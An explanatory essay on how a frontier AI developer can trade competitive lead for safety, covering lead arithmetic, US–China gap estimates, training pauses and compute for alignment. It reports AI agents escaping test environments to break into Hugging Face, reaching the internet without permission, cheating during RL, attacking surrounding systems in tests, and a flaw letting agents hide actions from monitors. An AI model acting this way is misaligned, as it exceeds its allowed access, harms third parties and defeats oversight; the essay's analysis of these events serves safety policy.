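# How a Leading AI Developer Could Spend Its Lead on Caution

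## What a lead is and what it costs to spend it

A small number of companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, compete to build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, known as the frontier. A company whose rivals are some months behind has a lead. It spends that lead when it accepts a smaller one in exchange for lower risk, by pausing development, shifting effort from its next model to safety, or checking its work for longer. A company far enough ahead can do this and still stay in first place, but if it overestimates its lead, it could fall behind a rival that takes less care.

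### How developers build and use a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing, computer code and other data, which gives it most of its knowledge. During reinforcement learning (RL), it attempts tasks, such as repairing a program or solving a maths problem, and the training software adjusts the weights based on the scores. A training run is one continuous process of this kind. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, uses three months as a rough length for a run. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) also notes that a model usually needs large-scale RL to reason well across many kinds of task.

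The developer then tests what the model can do, such as whether it could break into a computer network, and how it behaves. Staff often start using the model before anyone outside the company can. This stage, called internal deployment, includes using the model to write code and run experiments for its successors. Public release comes last, sometimes after a limited release to selected partners. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), Anthropic's employees had access to a model named Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company launched it on 7 April. The stages overlap, so a company can be testing one model while it trains the next.

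All of this runs on compute, the processing power of specialised chips in data centres. Anthropic calls compute "the most important ingredient" for developing frontier models. A company has a limited amount of it at any time. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, sorts the main uses into serving customers, safety research, and research that makes models more capable. The last of these includes final training runs, but most of the compute developers use goes to experiments, according to Epoch AI, because they have to find out what works before they commit to a big run.

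A developer that wants to be more careful has four main options. It can pause its training runs for some weeks or months, leaving its most capable model unchanged. It can move compute from building the next model to alignment research, work on making AI systems behave as intended and stay responsive to human oversight. It can test a finished model for longer before using it. Or it can delay public release, or limit it to a few partners, while keeping the model in house.

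### The accounting

A lead is the time a follower would need, at full pace, to reach the leader's current capability. The follower is the nearest rival, at home or abroad.

Write *r* for the leader's pace and *f* for the follower's, and let 1 stand for full pace. Each month the leader moves forward by *r* and the follower by *f*, so the lead shrinks by *f* − *r*:

lead after *t* months = starting lead − (*f* − *r*) × *t*

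If the leader stops completely for one month while the follower continues at full pace, then *r* is 0, *f* is 1, and the lead shrinks by one month, for example from six months to five.

Now suppose the leader works at half pace for three months. Its lead shrinks by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 months each month, or 1.5 months in total, so a six-month lead becomes four and a half. As long as the follower runs at full pace, the lead shrinks by the amount of progress the leader gives up, however it spreads the slowdown. Two months at half pace therefore use up as much of the lead as a one-month stop. Which option is better depends on what the developer does with the time.

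A sensible developer would keep part of its lead as a reserve, mostly because its estimate of that lead may be wrong. A developer with a six-month lead and a two-month reserve has four months to spend.

A developer can also spend each month of its lead only once. *How to think about slowing AI*, a 2023 essay, argues that if the leading developers all slow down early, they use up lead time they will want later, when systems are close to being dangerous and a month of safety work is worth more. The AI Futures Project agrees that late months are the valuable ones. However, it adds that if a company's security is poor but improving, going slowly now means there is less worth stealing while security is still weak, so the company might have more lead later.

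### Why the follower's pace depends on the leader

So far we have assumed that *f* stays at 1 whatever the leader does. In practice, some of the follower's progress comes from the leader, and that part dwindles when the leader slows.

One way a follower can catch up is distillation, which means putting questions to the leader's released models and training its own model on the answers. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that this reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold.

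Ideas also spread between developers, because researchers publish, gossip and change employers. Sometimes just learning that something is possible leads others to work hard on it. When OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers followed within months, some of them using several times less compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Epoch AI doubts that such copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. A follower that learned every trick on the day of a release would still have to train a new model, and the leader would move further ahead in the meantime. Leaders also learn from their followers' papers.

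Unlike either of these, theft makes a lead collapse at once instead of shrinking month by month. The weights of a finished model are a file, and a rival that steals the file gets the capability immediately if it has the chips to run it. The AI Futures Project judges that US companies are far from having security that could withstand a determined state. If that is right, some of any lead over China depends on Chinese intelligence services not stealing the weights.

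The AI Futures Project estimates that the US leads China by about 4 to 8 months in raw capability, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. Dividing the lead by the catch-up time gives the follower's pace, *f*. At the 6-month midpoint, the follower takes 12 months to cover 6 months' worth of ground, so it moves at half pace (*f* = 0.5). The ends of the range give a third and two thirds.

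At *f* = 0.5, a full stop of one month uses up half a month of lead, so a six-month lead would last a year. For a slowdown to half pace, we have to guess the value of *f*. If *f* falls linearly from 1 when the leader runs at full pace to 0.5 when the leader stops, it is 0.75 at half pace. Three months at that pace use up 3 × (0.75 − 0.5) = 0.75 months of lead, again half the earlier amount.

This discount is too uncertain to rely on heavily. The year is the group's judgement, and the proposals give no calculation for it. It is also an average over a long halt. When the leader stops, its existing models are still on sale and its recent ideas are still spreading, so the follower probably continues at nearly full speed for the first few months and slows down only when it has copied what is available. A one-month pause might therefore get very little of the discount. The estimate also assumes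 that the whole United States halts. If one American company stopped while the others went on, Chinese developers could distil the others' models instead.

### Why leads are hard to measure

Outsiders often cannot test the strongest models. Dating Mythos Preview's capability by its launch would put it at least six weeks too late. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which matched or beat the best American models on some tests. In an essay, scaling01 argued that the apparent catch-up came largely from OpenAI and Anthropic holding back stronger models that had presumably finished training, an inference that nobody outside the companies could have checked at the time. The essay also suggests that American companies test for longer before release, which could hide another month or so of lead.

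A follower can catch up in one skill and remain far behind in another, so the size of a lead also depends on the test. Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) after Kimi K3 beat its American rivals at front-end coding, the building of web pages and interfaces. But the model scored only about 39 percent on the hardest tier of a research-level mathematics benchmark, where some OpenAI and Anthropic models score close to 90, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. British and American government testers also found it well behind in hacking. In their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. Front-end coding is therefore a poor guide for a developer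 deciding how much caution its lead allows.

Even on a fair test, a gap in scores doesn't show how long the trailing developer would need to catch up. The Next Web (2026) reported that the distance between the best American and Chinese models had "collapsed to 2.7%". The figure comes from Stanford University's annual survey of AI, and it appears to be a 39-point difference in Arena ratings divided by the Chinese model's 1,464 points. Arena asks people to vote between two models' answers and turns the votes into ratings like those in chess. Such ratings have no natural zero, so a percentage of them means very little. A 39-point lead means that voters would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100. Within weeks of The Next Web's report, CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, was about eight months behind.

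Converting a gap in scores into months requires knowing how fast the top score rises. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It calculates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. An eight-point gap equals sixteen months at the slower rate and about seven at the faster one. But Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026, open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) trailed the frontier by an average of eight points and only four months, which implies that the top score was rising by about 24 points a year. The most likely reason is that scores jump when new models come out, so a long-run average is a poor guide to any particular period. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that Kimi K3 was fewer months behind than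 its predecessors but that "the months are denser now" (*On Kimi K3*, 2026).

A last difficulty is that most published gaps look backward, giving the time since the leader was where the follower is today. *How far behind are open models?* uses a careful version of this method. It sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and counts the months between the first closed model to cross a threshold and the first open one. The count leaves out thresholds that no open model has crossed, and some of those may turn out to have the longest delays.

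The lead as defined above is forward-looking: it measures how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position. A backward-looking gap measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, and the two can differ a lot. On the ECI, scaling01 put Kimi K3 between 4.4 and 5.3 months behind, looking backward. The same essay projected that Moonshot would match Mythos Preview's estimated score 8.6 months after that model's launch, and that the best Chinese models overall would take 11 months on their current trend. If the AI Futures Project's 4 to 8 months is a backward-looking gap, and the forward-looking one is nearer 9 to 11, then a year's catch-up after a halt implies that the follower runs at 0.7 to 0.9 of full pace, well above half. Half pace is usable as a working figure, but the evidence for it is thin.

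### Current estimates

Most estimates from 2026 put the United States four to nine months ahead of China. Epoch AI has the longest record, from 2023 to the end of 2025. Government testers have looked at narrower questions. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) compared the best open-weight model for hacking, which was Chinese, with the closed American models it matched. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a similar comparison from October. Dan Wang's figure, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, is a commentator's summary, not a measurement.

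| Source | Published | Comparison | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | data to December 2025 | Chinese and US models on the ECI since 2023 | 7 on average, range 4–14 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and leading US models | about 8 |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | open-weight and closed models on the ECI | 4 on average |
| scaling01 | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and US models on the ECI | 4.4–5.3 |
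| *On Kimi K3* | July 2026 | Kimi K3 and closed models, overall judgement | at least 4, best guess 6 |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | open-weight and closed models in hacking | 4–7 |
| AI Futures Project | August 2026 | US and China, raw capability | 4–8 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | open-weight and closed models in hacking | 6–7 |
| Freedom Frequency | November 2026 | US and Chinese developers | 6–9 |

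scaling01 found Kimi K3 only about a month and a half behind on a popular index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, an outlier that the table leaves out. That index gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where Chinese models do best, so it is probably a better guide to everyday usefulness than to the kind of lead discussed here. Six months is a fair central figure for the other estimates.

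The US leads China by much more in compute than in capability. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10 percent in China. Tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could extend the lead. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that the gap might grow to as much as nine months. Compute also affects how much of its lead a company uses up by slowing down, because companies with different amounts of compute move at different speeds even at full pace. On scaling01's fit, Anthropic's scores rose by 18 ECI points a year even without Mythos Preview, and Moonshot's by about 14. If those rates held, Anthropic could slow down by nearly a quarter without losing ground to Moonshot. Epoch AI expects this difference in speed to grow as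 companies with more compute run more copies of their best models to speed up their own research.

The gaps between American companies are smaller, and fewer estimates give them in months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) put Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 25 Arena points of each other in March, so voters would pick the top company's model over the fourth's only about 53 times in 100. Epoch AI's scores can be roughly converted to time. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on the ECI, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 150. At 14 points a year, OpenAI was less than two months behind Google and Anthropic was about three and a half months behind, but the margins of error are wide enough to reverse the order.

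The order had changed by August 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic were in front, Google's position looked "shakier", and xAI and Meta were gaining but had not caught up, according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). A company planning a long pause cannot count on a lead that can change hands within nine months.

For any single American developer, the follower that matters is probably another American developer, at most a few months behind. That rival has plenty of compute and its own research, and would lose little speed if the leader stopped, so the formula should use something close to full pace for it. The six-month lead and the half-pace discount both describe the United States as a whole. They would apply to one company's slowdown only if its domestic rivals slowed down with it, or if it had first moved well ahead of them.

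## Pausing training runs

A training pause is the most direct way to spend a lead, and both leading American developers tried it in 2026. OpenAI paused some of its training in late July and again in September. Anthropic paused part of its training in the summer, and later delayed the start of its next model from November to January. Neither company stopped development altogether. How much of its lead a developer uses up by pausing depends mostly on which work it continues.

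### What a developer can stop

Pretraining is the earliest stage a developer can pause. The run itself poses little danger, because a model in pretraining only predicts text and takes no actions, but delaying it postpones the arrival of a more capable model. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had chosen this kind of pause. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, according to a passage of his essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The security has to be ready before the model is, because a thief can take the weights as soon as they exist. During the pause, a developer can still improve its existing models with RL.

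A model can do harm during an RL run because it takes actions. Many RL tasks let it write and run code or use other software, and if cheating raises its score, training reinforces the cheating. A developer can pause RL for every model it means to release, or only in certain environments, the simulated settings in which a model attempts its tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a pause of the second kind, which lasted several weeks and covered higher-risk environments. During the pause, the company built a classifier, a program that flags suspicious actions, to monitor the model in those environments. Anthropic adjusted the classifier so that training would not reward the model for evading it.

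A developer can also hold back its largest planned run and continue with smaller ones. The small runs should show how the model's behaviour is changing before the company commits to the big one, but some problems can fail to appear in them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a run in which complex cheating became more common as training went on. A short trial might have ended before the problem was noticeable.

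The last candidate is research in which models run code, such as tests of how well they can hack. This is inference, or running a model, which many people would not consider training. OpenAI's most serious accident of 2026 happened during such tests, so pausing only training would not have prevented it.

Much useful work continues during all of these pauses. Staff can test new algorithms in small experiments, look for ways to train with less compute, and use existing models to write code and produce training data. Anthropic used two of its models "heavily" for such purposes in August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). When OpenAI paused, its other research and its work on customer products continued, Fortune (2026) reported. Developers spend most of their compute on experiments, so a pause that stops only the big runs can leave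 most of their chips in use.

### How much lead a pause uses up

During a pause, the leader's best model stops improving, and the lead shrinks as it would in a complete stop. But research continues, and when training restarts, the developer can regain some of the lost lead by building what it has learned into the next model.

Write *c* for the share of normal progress that continues during the pause and ends up in the next model. Once that model is finished:

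lead after a pause of *t* months = starting lead − (*f* − *c*) × *t*

This is the earlier formula with *c* in place of the leader's pace. Suppose a developer with a six-month lead pauses for two months while its follower runs at full pace, and half of the developer's normal progress continues (*c* = 0.5). The lead falls from six months to four during the pause and recovers to five afterwards, for a net loss of one month.

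The value of *c* is a guess, and it varies with the kind of pause. A developer that delays a run before it begins can still change the design to include new ideas. If it stops a run halfway, the design and much of the data are already fixed, so most new ideas must wait for the next model. A delay before pretraining should therefore set the developer back less than an interruption of the same length.

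Two things lower *c*. Some ideas work in small experiments but fail in large models, and a developer that has stopped its large runs cannot find out which. Developers also use their newest models to speed up research, so a pause that delays the next model leaves staff working with an older one.

A developer's reserve has to cover the most lead it would lose at any point, which can be more than it loses in the end. A developer with a lead of only two months would be level with its follower by the end of a two-month pause, even if it expected to regain one month of that lead afterwards. Customers, investors and the company's own staff would see that a rival had caught up, and the pressure to restart early would be greatest then.

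Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week pause would temporarily cut a three-month lead in half. If half of normal progress continued during the pause, the company would ultimately lose three weeks, or a quarter of its lead. The loss could be smaller still, because it depends on when the run would otherwise have started. Companies often miss their own schedules, and if Anthropic's chips or data would not have been ready until December, part of the pause would not have delayed the run.

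### Whether progress jumps when training resumes

A common objection to pauses is that compute and ideas accumulate while training is stopped, creating what researchers call an overhang, and then produce a sudden jump in capabilities when training resumes. One version is that the pause achieves nothing, because progress soon returns to where it would have been. A stronger version is that the pause makes things worse, because a large, sudden jump is more dangerous than several small ones.

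Compute accumulates less during a pause than people tend to assume. A developer cannot save idle chips' unused hours for later, but it can accumulate new chips if deliveries continue. A developer whose stock of chips doubles every year will have about 8 percent more after a six-week pause, enough for a slightly bigger run. After a year-long pause it would have twice as many, and the objection that compute accumulates would be much more serious.

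Ideas do pile up during a pause. In the example above, a month's worth of progress arrives all at once when the next model absorbs two months of research. The developer is still a month behind where it would have been. To end up ahead, it would have to do better research during the pause than it otherwise would have. It might manage this by giving the idle chips to its experimenters. A developer that normally spends a fifth of its research compute on big runs could give its experiments a quarter more compute. But doubling the compute for experiments doesn't double the number of good ideas, and the developer would lose whatever it would have learned from the big runs, so it seems unlikely to end up ahead.

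The objection is also in tension with the other main complaint about pauses, that they give away the lead. Both depend on *c*. If *c* is close to 1, progress recovers quickly after the pause and the developer loses almost none of its lead. If *c* is close to 0, the developer gives up a lot of lead and there is hardly any jump. A critic can worry about some of each, but the larger the jump, the less lead is lost.

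The stronger version is right that the gap between one model and the next gets wider. Tests on the old model then give less warning about the new one, and safeguards built for the old model may not hold. A developer can reduce this danger by restarting in stages, beginning with a small run and checking the model's behaviour before each larger one. It should use the pause to prepare for the next model as well as to fix what went wrong with the last. The pauses of 2026 lasted only weeks, so they provide little evidence about the size of any jump.

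### OpenAI's slowdown

In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking hacking tests escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI traced the break-in to its own models on 20 July. It stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly soon, and staff then reviewed the other workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume.

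Starting in late July, OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to look for weaknesses, and extend its monitoring.

A second concern arose on 7 August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a forthcoming model that had played no part in the July break-in. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the Critical level if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls.

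The public first heard of the two-week training pause on 18 August, after it had ended. OpenAI added in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its largest planned RL run was still on hold. It wanted to use smaller runs and tests to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. Many Astra workloads were also waiting for a place in new, better isolated environments.

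OpenAI sensibly moved its safety and alignment workloads to these environments first. Alignment researchers need to run the same models as everyone else, so a security shutdown stops their work too. If they return last, the pause uses up the developer's lead while delaying the research it is supposed to benefit.

The new monitoring continues to use compute after the pause ends. OpenAI estimated that it needs additional compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored. If half of a developer's research compute goes to monitored inference, the developer would have to cut all its research work by about 9 percent to fit the monitors within a fixed compute budget. If progress fell in proportion, eleven months of monitoring would reduce the developer's lead by about as much as a complete stop of one month. The actual reduction is probably smaller, since progress does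 not depend on compute alone. Even so, a permanent safeguard can easily reduce a developer's lead by more than the pause needed to install it.

On 26 August the big run was still on hold, and OpenAI acknowledged "significant cost and delays to frontier research". It restarted the run two days later. The hold lasted at most five and a half weeks, counting from the discovery of the break-in.

The evidence for restarting was thin. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says only that the company restarted the run after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold. The post also gives encouraging test results for Astra. In one test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 percent of trials,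 and Astra never did. But the paused run was for future versions of Astra, which might behave differently after more RL. OpenAI had asked for "more evidence of alignment" in August without saying how much would be enough, so outsiders could not judge whether it had met its own standard.

Astra came out a few weeks late, which Fortune (2026) attributed to the pause after the break-in. On 1 September, OpenAI expected a general release soon but would not give a date, and it planned to restrict the model's strongest hacking abilities to selected testers (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). About a week later, a British government spokesperson told ITPro that UK AISI had tested Astra "last week" before its public release (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*), so the release probably came in early September.

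On 20 September, just over three weeks after the big run restarted following the August repairs, another agent under test reached the internet without permission. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models again, and a member of its safety staff announced that all inference on the most capable models had stopped, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. This time, the company published its conditions for restarting while training was still paused: it would confirm that it had closed the gap and attack the system again to look for others.

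Training resumed on 1 October, no more than eleven days after the incident. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had barred internet access and directed teams of AI agents to try to break out of the restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* adds that it used its strongest models for these attacks. Such a test is a much better basis for restarting than a list of completed security work, because it can show that the work was inadequate, as it did in part here. The drawback is that a developer has to run a dangerous model inside an environment to find out whether the environment can hold it.

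OpenAI still decided for itself whether its repairs had worked. In an earlier pilot review, the outside evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes.

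### Was OpenAI spending its lead?

Some of the slowdown was clearly needed for repairs. OpenAI could not responsibly keep running models in an environment they had just broken out of, whatever its position in the race. Continuing to hold the big run after the two weeks ended looks more like a choice. By then, OpenAI was also responding to what its tests had found in Astra, under a policy it had first published in 2023. 杨 reports in *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练* that its chief executive, Sam Altman, denied that any single event had caused the slowdown and pointed to a series of research findings, with capabilities rising faster than expected. OpenAI's executives did not estimate how long the delay would last, so they had apparently not decided beforehand how much lead to give up.

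OpenAI also probably didn't have much of a lead to spend. It shared first place with Anthropic in August, and its lead over Chinese developers didn't protect it from a rival in the same city. It was risking its position, which is harder to do than giving up part of a comfortable lead.

A pause shrinks the lead by the same amount whatever the motive, but a pause to repair a failure improves safety less, because it brings a company back to the level of safety it thought it already had. It also comes late. One of OpenAI's teams had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, and the company later accepted that early signs should have led to an earlier response. A short pause in June to find out what those signs meant might have prevented the break-in and the longer pause that followed. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an AI commentator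 widely believed to work at OpenAI drew a similar lesson on social media, hoping that next time companies would slow down before anything went wrong.

Anthropic's delay in November is a clearer case of spending a lead. Amodei insisted that no incident, or credible suspicion of one, had prompted it. The company wanted a higher standard of safety before training its next generation of models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety projects. The events of the summer had shown every developer what weak security could lead to, but Anthropic acted before the new model existed, while it still had time to prepare.

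### Anthropic's August case against pausing

Three months earlier, Anthropic had argued that it did not need to pause. It published a 186-page risk report on 14 August, four days before OpenAI revealed its own pause. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic considered a pause on its most capable models unnecessary as long as it followed the report's safeguards, which it believed prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one.

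One reasonable argument against a pause is that if a developer can already contain its models, pausing training adds little safety and uses up lead the developer may need later.

Anthropic's own report gave grounds for doubting the assumption that the safeguards work. The company raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned behaviour in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents. It was also less confident in its assessment of one unreleased model than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability. A developer that can't measure how capable its model has become has trouble knowing whether safeguards designed for a weaker model are still enough. This is a reason to pause at least briefly to build better tests.

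An analyst who goes by ChrisGPT responded to the contrast between the two companies, telling Axios that if everyone else slowed down and Anthropic did not, Anthropic would most likely be the first to reach AGI (AI that matches people across most kinds of work). This holds even if Anthropic's safeguards were excellent. A company that pauses can lose first place to a rival that has not, so the pause makes the world safer only if that rival is careful too.

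Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed OpenAI's pause as a possible model for the future. She argued that companies should take "enough time" to meet a reasonable safety standard rather than pause for a fixed period. On this view, Anthropic could be right not to pause if it had met the standard. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. But he was not confident that either company would give itself enough time, since market pressure is strong and alignment is hard to verify from the inside.

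Around 1 September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some work. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it had paused training in higher-risk RL environments, stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, and briefly stopped its own hacking tests. Most RL had resumed by the time of the disclosure, but some environments still awaited a manual review or a better classifier. The pause followed incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July and lasted several weeks, so it was probably under way when the company published its case against pausing.

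The two statements are compatible because Anthropic had rejected a full pause on its most capable models and had paused only the riskiest parts of their training. People who read the August report as a refusal to slow down were mistaken, as were those who concluded that only OpenAI was giving up some of its competitive position. The companies disagreed mostly about how much to stop. By November, Anthropic had moved well beyond its August position by delaying pretraining.

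### Using all compute for customers

The strictest kind of pause would require a developer to use all its compute to serve outside customers. The company could keep selling access to its existing models, but it could not train new ones, run experiments or let its staff use AI agents for research. This might be called an all-inference pause, since the chips would only run finished models.

The main advantage of pausing all training runs is that it avoids arguments about which experiments are harmless. It also keeps revenue coming in and doesn't interrupt service to customers, but the developer gives up nearly all its progress during the pause. Staff could still think and write, so *c*, the fraction of normal progress that continues, might be around 0.1. A two-month pause would then use up 1.8 months of lead against a follower at full pace, compared with one month if half of normal progress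 continued.

The rule has several loopholes. An RL run uses much of its compute on inference, while the model attempts its tasks. During the pause, a developer could have its model make millions of attempts, disguise them as customer traffic, and store the results for later training. Real customers' corrections and ratings can also become training data, and a company with spare chips could offer cheap or free service to collect more of them.

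A developer could also route its research through a customer. An affiliated or friendly start-up could buy access to the models, have them write code and training data for the next generation, and sell the results back. Employees could do the same from personal accounts. To close these gaps, the rule would have to exclude anyone with ties to the developer, limit how much one customer can buy, and forbid the developer to train on the data it collects. It would also have to cover rented chips, and an inspector would need access to the developer's records to enforce any of this.

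Taken literally, the rule forbids safety research, because alignment researchers train and test models too. A long pause would then use up the lead without producing the knowledge the developer needs to continue safely. If the rule makes an exception for safety, the developer can relabel other research as safety work, and even real safety work can make models more capable. The developer could allow a fixed amount of compute for safety research and have outsiders approve the projects.

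The pause might even help rivals catch up. If the leader used all its chips to serve customers, it could sell far more answers at lower prices, and a rival could train its own models on those answers, which is called distillation. A single company with a lead of a few months would lose too much of it by using the all-inference pause routinely. The pause makes more sense as a brief emergency stop, or as part of an agreement that also binds the main rivals.

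### What a pause should set out in advance

A company can easily announce a pause and then not fully carry it out. OpenAI disclosed its two-week RL pause only after it had ended, and Anthropic disclosed its summer pause only after most of its RL had resumed, so nobody outside could compare what the companies did during the pauses with what they had promised. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the temporary slowdowns were a good first step. Adler wanted them to become predictable and verifiable, and thought companies still lacked serious preventive controls.

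A developer should first state the scope of the pause, because "pausing training" could mean anything from a few RL environments to every large run in the company. It should name the stages and models covered, set a limit on the compute for any run that continues, and address research work in which models run code. It should also explain what will happen to the chips that become free. If they all go to capability experiments, the pause will use up less of the developer's lead, but it will also do less for safety.

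It should then name the work needed during the pause and explain why that work requires one. Rebuilding a test environment requires a pause because models cannot safely run in the old environment, but writing a better policy probably does not. Anthropic gave two clear aims for its November delay, weight security and alignment, though it could have pursued both to some extent while pretraining went ahead.

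The hardest part of planning a pause is setting the conditions for resuming. A date is easy to check but gives no assurance that the work is finished. A safety standard gives more assurance, but the developer may be tempted to lower it as its rivals catch up. Anthropic combined the two. According to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026), it set January as the earliest date and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by then, which leaves open how much progress would be enough.

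A good test needs a pass mark and enough trials. If a model makes no attempt to escape in 300 independent trials, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on the true rate at 3 divided by 300, or 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. After 1,000 clean trials, the limit falls to 0.3 percent. At that rate, an RL run with 100,000 task attempts could still include 300 escape attempts, so the environment has to contain the model even when it misbehaves. The calculation also assumes that the model acts the same way in tests as in training, which may not be true if it can tell them apart.

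Someone also needs the authority to apply the conditions. After the July break-in, OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. The person who approves a restart should not be responsible for a model that is behind schedule.

A developer might announce that it will pause every RL run above a certain size for at least six weeks while it rebuilds its test environments. It would restart only after an outside team, given an agreed amount of compute and time, has failed to break out of them and the model has passed a fixed number of behaviour tests. It would also set a limit on how much of its lead it is willing to lose. If it reached that limit before finishing the work, its board would have to decide openly whether to draw on the reserve or accept the risk of restarting.

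## Moving compute and staff to alignment research

A pause helps little unless people use the time to make the next model safer. A developer can also support that work directly by moving chips and researchers from building the next model to alignment research. Development then continues at a slower pace, and the company can keep this up for years. The safety gain depends on whether the company has enough good researchers and ideas to use the chips.

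### What safety compute buys

Much safety compute goes to experiments on models. Researchers can train several copies of a model on different data and compare them to find out why it cheats. They can also give a small model a hidden flaw and see whether their tests detect it. Rare behaviour takes a lot of compute to study, because showing that it occurs in fewer than 0.01 percent of trials requires about 30,000 trials in which it never appears. If each trial takes an agent an hour, testing for one kind of misbehaviour means running a frontier model for 30,000 hours.

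Automated oversight, in which one model monitors another, uses compute for as long as the monitored model is working. In August, OpenAI estimated an overhead of this kind at about 20 percent. A developer can turn extra chips almost directly into more monitoring, but they don't help if the monitor cannot recognise what the other model is doing.

Interpretability is the study of the calculations inside a neural network. Researchers record a model's internal activity while it processes a great deal of text, use software to sort the activity into recurring patterns, and try to work out what each pattern represents. The recording and sorting take a lot of compute. Deciding whether a pattern means the model is lying or only reading about a lie takes human judgement, so a developer will often run short of researchers before compute.

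Some alignment problems are held back by a lack of ideas. Nobody has a reliable test for whether a model that behaves well now will still do so when it is much more capable, and ten times the compute would not produce one by itself. Other work is slow because each step depends on the one before. In the OpenAI run where complex cheating became more common as training went on, researchers could not study the late stage until the run had reached it. So a developer that saves all its safety compute for the last month before a launch will probably learn less than one that spreads the same amount over a year.

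A developer can also use safety compute to run AI agents that do alignment research. If the agents did it well, compute could make up for a shortage of human researchers.

### What developers have promised and disclosed

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety research. In July 2023 it set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and pledged the team 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to providing the 20 percent. The team had apparently never learned how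 OpenAI would calculate that share, including whether it would provide the compute in equal yearly amounts or mostly at the end.

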